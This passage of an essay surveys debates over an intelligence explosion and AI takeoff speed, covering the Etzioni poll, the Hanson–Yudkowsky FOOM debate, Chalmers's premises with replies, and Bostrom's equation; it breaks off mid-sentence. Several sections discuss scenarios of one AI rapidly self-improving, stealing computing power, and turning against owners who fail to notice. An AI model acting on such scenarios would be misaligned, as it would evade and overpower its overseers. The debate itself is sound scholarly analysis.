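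The poll's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
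| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

According to Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the fellows who replied included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

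Very few of these fellows expected superintelligence soon, and so far they have been right. By March 2026, ten years after the poll, no system had met Bostrom's definition. But the other answers are hard to interpret. A fellow who saw a 45 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years could reasonably choose "more than 25 years", and so could one who expected it in 3000. Walsh thought it was hard to draw many conclusions from such an ambiguous question with such broad answers. The poll also had no question about how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI.

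### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was annoyed to find his answer presented as a lack of concern. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing and then drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom had asked about danger in his own survey, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly.

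Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell answered that by this reasoning people should also ignore climate change. Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence arriving soon, and he thought the dates in his own surveys were too early. Dafoe and Russell also said that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That claim would have overstated the result too, because the poll did not measure how certain respondents were.

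Whether a distant date is reassuring depends on how long preparation takes. If researchers needed thirty years to learn how to control a superintelligent machine, and the machine were 35 years away, they would have to start within five years. Waiting for clearer signs would be more reasonable if the takeoff were gradual, because people would get practice with weaker systems first. Etzioni's data could not show how long preparation would take or whether the takeoff would be gradual.

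Dafoe and Russell also doubted that experts could rule out an early breakthrough. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against certainty, but it is a single case, and Good's four dates show that experts can also expect breakthroughs too early.

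In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data and wrote that "time will tell". The year before, he had gone further than the poll's results, telling Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. By 2025 language models could hold long conversations and write working software, so he was right only if he meant AI that fully equals people.

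### Who counted as an expert

The panel and the poll both relied on experienced AI researchers as the best judges of the singularity. These researchers knew what their programs could do and how much work each advance had taken, which outsiders often did not. But long-range forecasting is a different skill, and the rise of deep learning surprised many of them.

They also had reasons to avoid the subject. AI researchers had promised too much in the past and lost funding for it, in slumps known as "AI winters". AAAI's 2025 report says that other computer scientists often viewed the field with scepticism, and that many machine learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed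 away for fear of being mistaken for crackpots.

Science fiction and popular futurism made this worse. The interim report discussed Kurzweil alongside novels and films about robots out of control, and mentioned his book and a forthcoming film as signs of growing alarm among non-experts. Horvitz compared the new technological prophets to believers in the Rapture, when Christians are to be taken up to heaven. The comparison has some force as an account of why people find the idea attractive, since Kurzweil did promise much longer lives, but it does not weaken Good's argument. Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and that the panel found them alarmist. Outsiders went on supplying most of the warnings as long as respectable researchers avoided the subject.

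### Panel members in 2025 and 2026

Seven of the 25 members served again on AAAI's second panel, which reported in March 2025: Horvitz, Selman, Etzioni, Tambe, Thomas Dietterich, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone. The new report devoted a chapter to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as people. Its chapter on ethics and safety acknowledged that some "futuristic" thinking was no longer futuristic. Mackworth, who led the chapter on robots and other AI with bodies, saw no intrinsic obstacle so far to building machines that perform at human level or beyond. But the profession had not fully accepted Kurzweil's view. TechSpot reported that 76 percent of 475 respondents to the panel's survey thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

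Selman had suggested in his slides that combining perception, learning, reasoning and planning would transform AI. In 2025 he described the "reintegration" of AI's separate subfields as an exciting trend, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2025). That December, Horvitz and Russell discussed AGI in a video for AAAI, as AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announced.

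Horvitz now sounds much less comfortable than his panel did. He and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, have warned that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their view that AI systems are already designing and refining other AI systems. This is an early form of the process that his panel doubted would lead to an intelligence explosion. In a February 2026 talk, Horvitz said that AI would change the "trajectory of human existence", according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). But he compared AI to steam power and electricity, which took society decades to absorb, and expected the transformation to still be under way in twenty years.

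## Hanson against Yudkowsky: one fast-improving AI or a growing economy of them?

The AAAI panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion but gave few reasons. A few months before it met, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, had argued the question in much more detail. Hanson, who had commented on Moravec's paper, taught economics at George Mason University. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years in computer research, including AI. Yudkowsky had taught himself AI theory and worked at the institute he had founded.

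Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. They debated again in June 2011 before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's online encyclopedia entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A book of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, with almost unprecedented effects. At Jane Street, someone asked whether a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the world. Both said yes, and Hanson thought a phone-sized one probably could too.

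Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the word "fast" in his forecast, while Hanson objected to "local".

### Hanson's growth modes

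Hanson based his forecast on economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided the human past into eras in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate, separated by short transitions to much faster growth.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | Not applicable | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
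| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

The hunting figure comes from population growth. About 10,000 human ancestors lived two million years ago, and about 4 million people were alive when farming began. This 400-fold increase is a little under nine doublings, each taking roughly 230,000 years.

If the next transition resembles the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250:

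15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

15 years ÷ 250 = 3 weeks

Hanson's article gives a doubling time of "from a week to a month", which does not follow from these figures. It fits better with his 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the model he preferred, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy had not yet reached because the change from farming was still under way. Dividing that time by the model's speed-up factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A second model in the paper fits the data almost as well but gives a range of 18 days to four years.

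The preferred model also implied that industry's faster growth, with output doubling every 6.3 years, would become dominant around 2020. The economy has not moved towards that rate. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

The date of the next transition is just as uncertain. If the industrial era lasts about as many doublings as the hunting or farming era did, the next transition was already overdue in 2008. Hanson also suggested an earlier era in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. He calculated that the transition would come by about 2075 if the industrial era lasted as many doublings as that one.

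There may not be separate eras. Hanson compared his curves with a hyperbola like von Foerster's. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10 percent on average, against 1.7 percent for his preferred model. But his model had many more adjustable parameters, so it should be expected to fit more closely. The blog post *a note on historical economic growth* treats the question as open, since modern growth could come from continuous acceleration or from a new mode. Hanson thought it foolish to trust the pattern completely, and told Yudkowsky it had a 25 to 50 percent chance of not continuing.

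Hanson's economic explanation does not depend on the statistics or require a machine smarter than a person. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so cheap machines that could replace people would affect nearly everything. Manufacturers could build these machines much faster than parents can raise workers. Their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and more people using computers would lead to more ways of improving them.

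Hanson opposed FOOM but still expected a fast transition. If it resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about who would share in this growth.

### Why Hanson expected improvements to spread

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that would secretly use its tools to improve one another until it could suddenly dominate most industries. He asked his readers what would persuade them to invest.

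Hanson thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

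Hanson later made the same point about cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because its people and businesses fitted together in ways nobody fully understood. A brilliant theory of cities would not let someone build a far better New York in the desert, because a city works by getting a great many details right. He thought minds were similar. Most of their power came from accumulated knowledge, skills and routines, which he called content, and less from their overall design, or architecture.

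He also argued that innovations leak to competitors. A company can hire a rival's engineers, copy its products or buy its parts, so the rival rarely keeps an advantage for long. Leakage seems to have increased over time. The first form of life left no trace of any competitor, and early humans displaced their relatives. But when farming spread, Hanson thought, about half the change came from farmers taking over land and half from neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. In the Industrial Revolution, Edinburgh gained from starting early but did not take over the world.

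Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains built from scans that show every part of every neuron. He thought this would take about two to six decades.

Hanson admitted at Jane Street that this route weakened his case for gradual change. An emulation would not work at all until it was right, and it would then have all the abilities of the person scanned. If computing were already cheap when scanning became good enough, the first team to succeed could immediately run a huge number of copies. Hanson saw a real risk of one team suddenly gaining power this way, but thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

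### Yudkowsky's closed loop

Yudkowsky thought Hanson, like Kurzweil, was extending a trend past the point where its cause would change. He argued that progress should speed up if minds that thought a million times faster than people took over invention. He would not say by how much, because he thought his theory could support only rough conclusions.

Yudkowsky distinguished several levels of improvement. Evolution designed the human brain, brains discovered methods such as science, and people used those methods to learn about gravity and build bridges. Better knowledge led to more knowledge, but it hardly changed the brain. An AI that could rewrite the program it thinks with could use its knowledge to redesign its own mind. It could work out a better way of storing memories, as it would solve any other problem, and then install the solution in itself.

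Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. If its owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount each year, but if the owner reinvests it, the total grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky expected connecting the steps between evolution and a finished bridge to have a much bigger effect than compound interest, because each step was already growing on its own. He thought the AI would either soon stop improving or improve extremely fast. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require just the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

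Yudkowsky had examples of self-improvement stopping. A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run, can make itself faster by translating its own code, but only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and used these to make a few more improvements, but then stalled. Yudkowsky thought both programs were too weak to keep improving, but he had no example of a program that had succeeded.

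Hanson tried to test the theory against history. He reasoned that if changes in the process of improvement matter most, the largest accelerations should have followed inventions such as writing and science. But few early farmers could write, and writing did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without producing an industrial revolution. He suspected that the industrial revolution had depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large economy to support them.

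Yudkowsky answered that growth was a poor measure of what he meant. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20 percent better but need 10 percent more food, so the number of wolves would fall as the better design spread. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to justify his confidence. The lack of such data was a serious weakness in Yudkowsky's argument, though the record Hanson relied on contained only two well-dated transitions, and neither involved minds redesigning themselves.

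### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, Yudkowsky tried to state the problem more precisely in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much an AI would gain by using its improved abilities to improve itself further, which he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

Suppose an AI begins with 100 improvements of similar size, and each helps it find k more. The table shows how many it finds in each later round.

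| Round | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 33 | 100 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 619 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 3,834 |

With k at 0.8, the total never exceeds 500 improvements, however many rounds there are. With k at 1.2, the AI passes 500 in the third round and keeps improving until k falls.

The table has no dates because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. If the AI needs a week to rewrite and test its software, twenty rounds take less than five months. If each round requires a new generation of chips and takes two years, twenty rounds take forty years.

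Yudkowsky used the first man-made nuclear chain reaction to explain this difference. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a pile of uranium and graphite until each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If each neutron had still led to 1.0006 more but none had been delayed, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken a second and a half.

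For an AI, better software is like the prompt neutrons and new chip factories are like the delayed ones. Yudkowsky thought an AI could improve its software and buy or steal computing power on existing machines, so it could become very powerful before it needed a new factory. He described three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. If the return on work w is the natural logarithm of w, a million units of work yield a gain of 13.8. Adding that gain to the million and starting again yields almost exactly 13.8 once more, so reinvestment achieves nothing.
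- In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the work, and growth speeds up everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 without any long delay, and one AI improves itself faster than the rest of the world can respond.

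The report left the size of k as an open problem. Its example also weakens the keyhole argument, because the Chicago pile grew slowly for 28 minutes without any remarkable coincidence in the laws of physics. Part of the reaction depended on a slow process, and an AI that needs experiments, electricity or chips might also grow slowly. Fermi was also adjusting the pile carefully, which supports Yudkowsky's worry about people who start such a process without understanding it.

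### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence for a sudden gain in ability was the difference between chimpanzees and people. He argued roughly as follows:

1. The two lines separated about five million years ago, still share about 95 percent of their DNA, and have almost the same brain areas.
2. Evolution works too slowly to have built much new machinery in that time. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, about six times.
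3. People nevertheless do science and run economies, while chimpanzees can take part in neither.
4. A modest change in the design of a mind can therefore produce an enormous change in what it can do, and one AI project might make such a change before its competitors.

He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where a caller who gets only 90 percent of the digits right does not reach the person at all.

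Yudkowsky also used the comparison to answer people who expected ever smaller gains. Evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. When he announced the 2013 report, he added that the growth of human ancestors' brains was evidence of rising returns on brain size. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so evolution would keep enlarging it only if the extra tissue was more useful than before, presumably because the wiring had improved. He did not think this showed how much smarter an AI would become with a given amount of extra hardware.

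Yudkowsky was more cautious about the comparison in 2008 than in 2011. In the 2008 posts he said it only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because a few million years were enough for much complex adaptation, and the difference might be the sum of many changes. At Jane Street in 2011 he said there had not been time for any major changes to the brain's architecture. The 2008 version is easier to defend, but it makes his argument considerably weaker.

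Hanson accepted that something important had happened, but thought it was probably the ability to pass on culture. Once people had language, they could keep one another's discoveries and add to them, and he attributed most of humanity's power to what it had accumulated since then. He expected ordinary humanity to outcompete a group of people with better brains who lived in a forest, cut off from everyone else.

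Chimpanzees could not copy the advance, because useful genes do not normally pass between species. Hanson expected AI projects to behave more like companies, which can copy one another, than like species. He also thought that chimpanzees' social instincts held them back more than their intelligence did, and that tame ones could do many jobs. Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied that many laboratory roles did not require much intelligence, which got a laugh but avoided the question.

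Yudkowsky had also cited Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up communication skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi grew up in human culture but did not become a scientist. His case is good evidence that culture is not enough without a brain that can use it, but it does not show how many similar thresholds lie above the human level. Hanson pressed this point in the live debate, asking how many more such advances remained for the AI in the basement to find. Yudkowsky thought it needed only one or two.

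Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also proposed judging takeoff by how fast world output doubles, gave a different reply in 2018. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science, technology or passing on culture, because those abilities were of little use until several of them came together. There could therefore be simple changes that would make a chimpanzee much better at technology but that evolution had not favoured.

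AI developers do look for such changes. A company that wants a program to do research will train and pay for even a poor version, then improve it. Developers should therefore find the large, easy gains early, leaving a smoother path to human ability. Christiano's reply is stronger than Hanson's remarks about tameness because it explains the chimpanzee comparison while accepting that the gap is real. It would fail if developers, like evolution, were overlooking an ability that became valuable only when it was nearly complete.

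### One basement or many

During the live debate, Yudkowsky tried to separate the question of whether a much better way of thinking than the brain's was possible from the question of whether a single project would find it first and keep it. He pointed out that his laptop ran at two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year every 31 seconds. He said it would live through the time since Socrates in about eight hours, though the correct figure is about 21.

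Hanson replied that many people had such laptops in their basements, and that computers had existed for decades without greatly changing the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like a human mind.

They also disagreed about how much was left to discover. After reading surveys of cognitive science, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, and probably not a hundred. Hanson thought the brain contained millions of useful routines and a machine would have to obtain most of them.

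Hanson and Yudkowsky's remaining disagreement was over whether AIs could trade what they learned. In their reprinted posts, Yudkowsky argued that AI systems differed so much in design that an improvement to one would be useless to another, and that even two AIs of the same design might form different internal concepts of an apple. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, once developers learned what worked and had commercial reasons to follow common standards.

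*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* identifies a premise that Hanson and Yudkowsky both needed to examine, that an AI progresses fastest by improving itself. Self-improvement gives an AI a compounding advantage, but the AI wins alone only if this premise holds. If buying tools and sharing results were faster, a secretive AI would fall behind a cooperative one.

### How the predictions have fared

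Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project Lenat began in 1984 to type common-sense knowledge into a computer as millions of logical statements. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought it stored words without understanding them. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or the wrong kind. Language models later learned far more from ordinary text, without using Cyc.

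AI has also advanced much further than brain emulation, as Yudkowsky expected. He was right, too, that a system with human-like ability in a demanding field could learn many others. A single language model can translate, write software and discuss medicine, whereas Hanson had expected progress to require many separately developed skills.

Yudkowsky did much worse on computing power. In 2008 he suspected that a well-designed program could match a human mind on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps one from 1996. The current boom in AI began in 2012, when researchers used graphics processors to train a much larger image-recognition network than ordinary chips allowed. For years afterwards, developers doubled the computation used in their largest training runs about every six months. A 2008 desktop performing 100 billion operations a second would need about three million years for the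 10²⁵ operations in a large modern training run.

He could answer that he was describing what a superb designer could do, and that algorithms have since become several times more efficient every year. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it. A much more efficient design may still exist, but the next fifteen years would have badly surprised people who followed his view in 2008.

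Hanson also described the industry more accurately. In the 2000s Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a self-improving AI with a small staff. The most capable systems have instead come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computers, employ large teams and sell their products to the public. Thousands of engineers have contributed small improvements. The transformer, the design behind most of these systems, was a large insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, but its inventors published it in 2017 and their competitors copied it.

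The evidence on sharing is mixed. Methods spread easily, and researchers can connect a language model to a vision model or average the weights of two networks trained from the same starting point. Separately trained models are much harder to combine, and developers usually reuse little of an old model when they train a new one. They can train one model on another's answers, which transfers some of what the other model has learned but does not directly merge the two.

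Hanson and Yudkowsky each have evidence for their views on how much AI needs human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky said this showed that centuries of accumulated skill were worth little. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow programs to do well without such knowledge. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play it against itself millions of times. DeepMind first trained its program for *StarCraft II*, a more complicated game, on recordings of human players, and language models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. So far the most general systems have needed human content first, even when they later learned things that no person had taught them.

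### What the two sides made of the results

Yudkowsky has said that he was wrong, but that reality turned out even further from Hanson's view than from his own. AI based on neural networks became more capable and more general than he had argued in 2008, and did so much earlier. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". His assessment is fair on generality, but less convincing as a verdict on the whole debate, because computing power and large companies played a much bigger part than he had led readers to expect.

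In 2023, Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, while Hanson had clearly done better on computing power, the amount of capital required, and large projects selling their work to the world. He also favoured Hanson on the value of human content and Yudkowsky on how little developers reuse from one system to the next. But he thought it reasonable to wait before judging most of the disputes, since neither man believed the decisive period had arrived.

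Hanson still considers FOOM very unlikely. In 2023 he argued that it would require an AI to find a method of self-improvement far better than anyone else's, keep improving over an enormous range without its owners noticing, and then turn against them. He does expect our descendants, including artificial ones, to eventually have values very different from ours. He is readier than Yudkowsky to accept such machines as heirs, so someone could share his forecast and still consider the outcome a disaster.

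Nobody has yet tested the central claim on either side. AI now speeds up the work of AI companies, but people still direct the research and companies still have to buy the chips, so the loop Yudkowsky described is only partly closed. He expected progress to look fairly ordinary while people were still driving it, and to change once the AI could continue without them. The world economy has not entered a new growth mode either. Hanson suggested that such a mode might first exist as a small sector growing at the new rate, well before it affected total growth. If he is right, economists should be able to find some part of the economy that doubles every few weeks and keeps doing so as it grows, with many competing owners sharing the gains.

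## Chalmers and Bostrom: the argument as premises and as an equation

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples, such as farming, chimpanzees and uranium. Two philosophers then tried to state exactly what someone must believe to expect an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers wrote the argument out as premises in 2010, and Nick Bostrom put its central step into an equation in 2014. Both versions depend on how much harder an AI becomes to improve as it gets better, which neither philosopher could measure.

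### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He then argued as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
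2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. A fifty-year takeoff would therefore fit the argument, although he thought "within years" was also a reasonable reading of "soon after". He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades (by 2040), but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

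A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Wars, shortages, bans and lack of interest all count. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the argument would be almost trivially true if "defeater" meant anything that prevents superintelligence. Under his definition, for example, premise 3 would be false if smarter machines turned out to be no better at designing machines.

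Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might see no advantage in creating its own replacement. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers supported premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in software, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. He later gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and observers would exist only on planets where it had that luck.

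Premise 2 requires AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Brain copying, Chalmers's best argument for premise 1, therefore gives little direct support to premise 2, though he expected copied brains to speed up the search for a better method. Machine learning fits premise 2 much better, since developers can enlarge a network, train it for longer or improve its learning algorithm.

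### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a machine, AI₁, that is more intelligent than they are by some amount δ. AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on. This process leads to superintelligence only if each machine can build another that is more intelligent by at least δ. People's ability to build AI₁ does not guarantee this.

Chalmers filled the gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the best machine it can design is 10 percent more intelligent than the best one they could design. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence, which takes 49 generations of 10 percent gains if superintelligence means a hundred times human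 intelligence.

As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought their ability to design things differed fairly little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This suggests that small gains in ability can have large effects. The comparison only weakly supports the thesis, though, because the computer Turing designed was not a better designer than he was.

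In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeated a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in one of his audiences had suggested. A "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and pupils' brains have limits. AI design may be different, but someone has to show that it is, because Good's argument as worded would prove a teaching explosion just as well.

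The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence, because steady percentage gains become equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers suggested removing the concept of intelligence from the argument. The argument then needs only an ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as science.

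### McDermott's objection

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers, eight of them by AI researchers. Chalmers counted about four contributors who wholeheartedly expected a singularity and about seven who wholeheartedly rejected it.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made the most mathematical objection in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012). He pointed out that a sequence can keep rising forever without passing a certain limit if each gain is sufficiently smaller than the last. The table starts with a machine that scores 100 and compares three ways its successors might improve.

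| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) | Gains shrink slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 156 |

If the gains halve with each generation, every machine is better than the one before, but none reaches 122. If they shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/n, the score has no limit, but it grows so slowly that for most purposes it might as well have one. It takes more than 600 generations to double.

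Chalmers answered that his argument already excluded such sequences, because he had defined each new machine as better than the last by at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone will ever build an AI₂. If δ is 10 points, the second machine in the middle column gains only 5.5 and does not count as one. Chalmers had used the same halving figures in 2010 to illustrate diminishing returns, which he considered perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. Neither he nor McDermott had data on which column real machines would follow. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no respondent had focused on the proportionality thesis.

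McDermott also argued that no method of improvement can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method would probably not be enough, but expected smarter machines to keep finding new ones. He added that machines might stop getting cleverer soon after passing people, but still become vastly faster and more numerous. In his view, a system that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be very close to superintelligence.

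Chalmers had less trouble with other respondents. Igor Aleksander, who worked on neural networks, thought that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design better ones. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might not need such knowledge. Jürgen Schmidhuber, by contrast, thought philosophers should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because his own designs for self-improving programs, called Gödel machines, had nearly brought it about. Chalmers noted that the working programs lagged far behind the theory.

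### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Chalmers's fallback relies on speed, but Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist at the Australian National University, doubted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that more speed is the same as more intelligence. He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, and asked what they and the people outside would each observe as the computers running the programs improved.

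If the computers speed up the programs and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice no change in their own world. If they can observe the real world, they see it slow down and, if the speed-up is hyperbolic, almost stop. Outsiders see the simulated society become too fast to follow. They can record it and replay it in slow motion until it becomes too fast for their recorders as well. What remains might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from noise. Neither group would witness an intelligence explosion, even if one happened.

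If the extra computing power goes into adding more programs instead, no individual becomes smarter, though the society as a whole might. If it speeds up one program but not its surroundings, the program has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter suspected there is a limit to how much anyone can work out from a given amount of information.

He also asked whether intelligence itself has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, thinking faster cannot improve on perfect play. Hutter measures intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ideal agent called AIXI, which would need infinite computing power, scores the maximum. He doubted that people were close to that maximum but could not rule it out.

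A quantity can become infinite even when the score it is calculated from is bounded. If a score I rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I reaches 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the practical example of the average time a system runs between mistakes. This time becomes infinite when the system gets every task right, but getting every task in a set right is neither impossible nor very strange.

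Chalmers was more inclined to think both groups would notice something. Outsiders would see effects in the real world, and if the programs converted more and more matter into computers, outsiders would have at least a brief period of contact with them or die suddenly. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. He agreed that it was hard to separate gains in speed from gains in intelligence. His answer seems right for AI as companies use it now, because they want it to affect the outside world and so are speeding up machines relative to everything else. But Hutter's distinction matters, because faster or cheaper thinking is much easier to measure than better thinking.

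### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom, then at Oxford, took up the same problem in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by how long machines take to get from human level to superintelligence:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
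- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.

Many people would call a takeoff of two months sudden, but Bostrom's label for it is "moderate". His equation for the speed is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", how strongly it resists improvement. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the "crossover", the system supplies most of it. If the system devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, and people's share becomes negligible, O can be replaced by I. The result then depends on R.

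If recalcitrance is constant, R = k and
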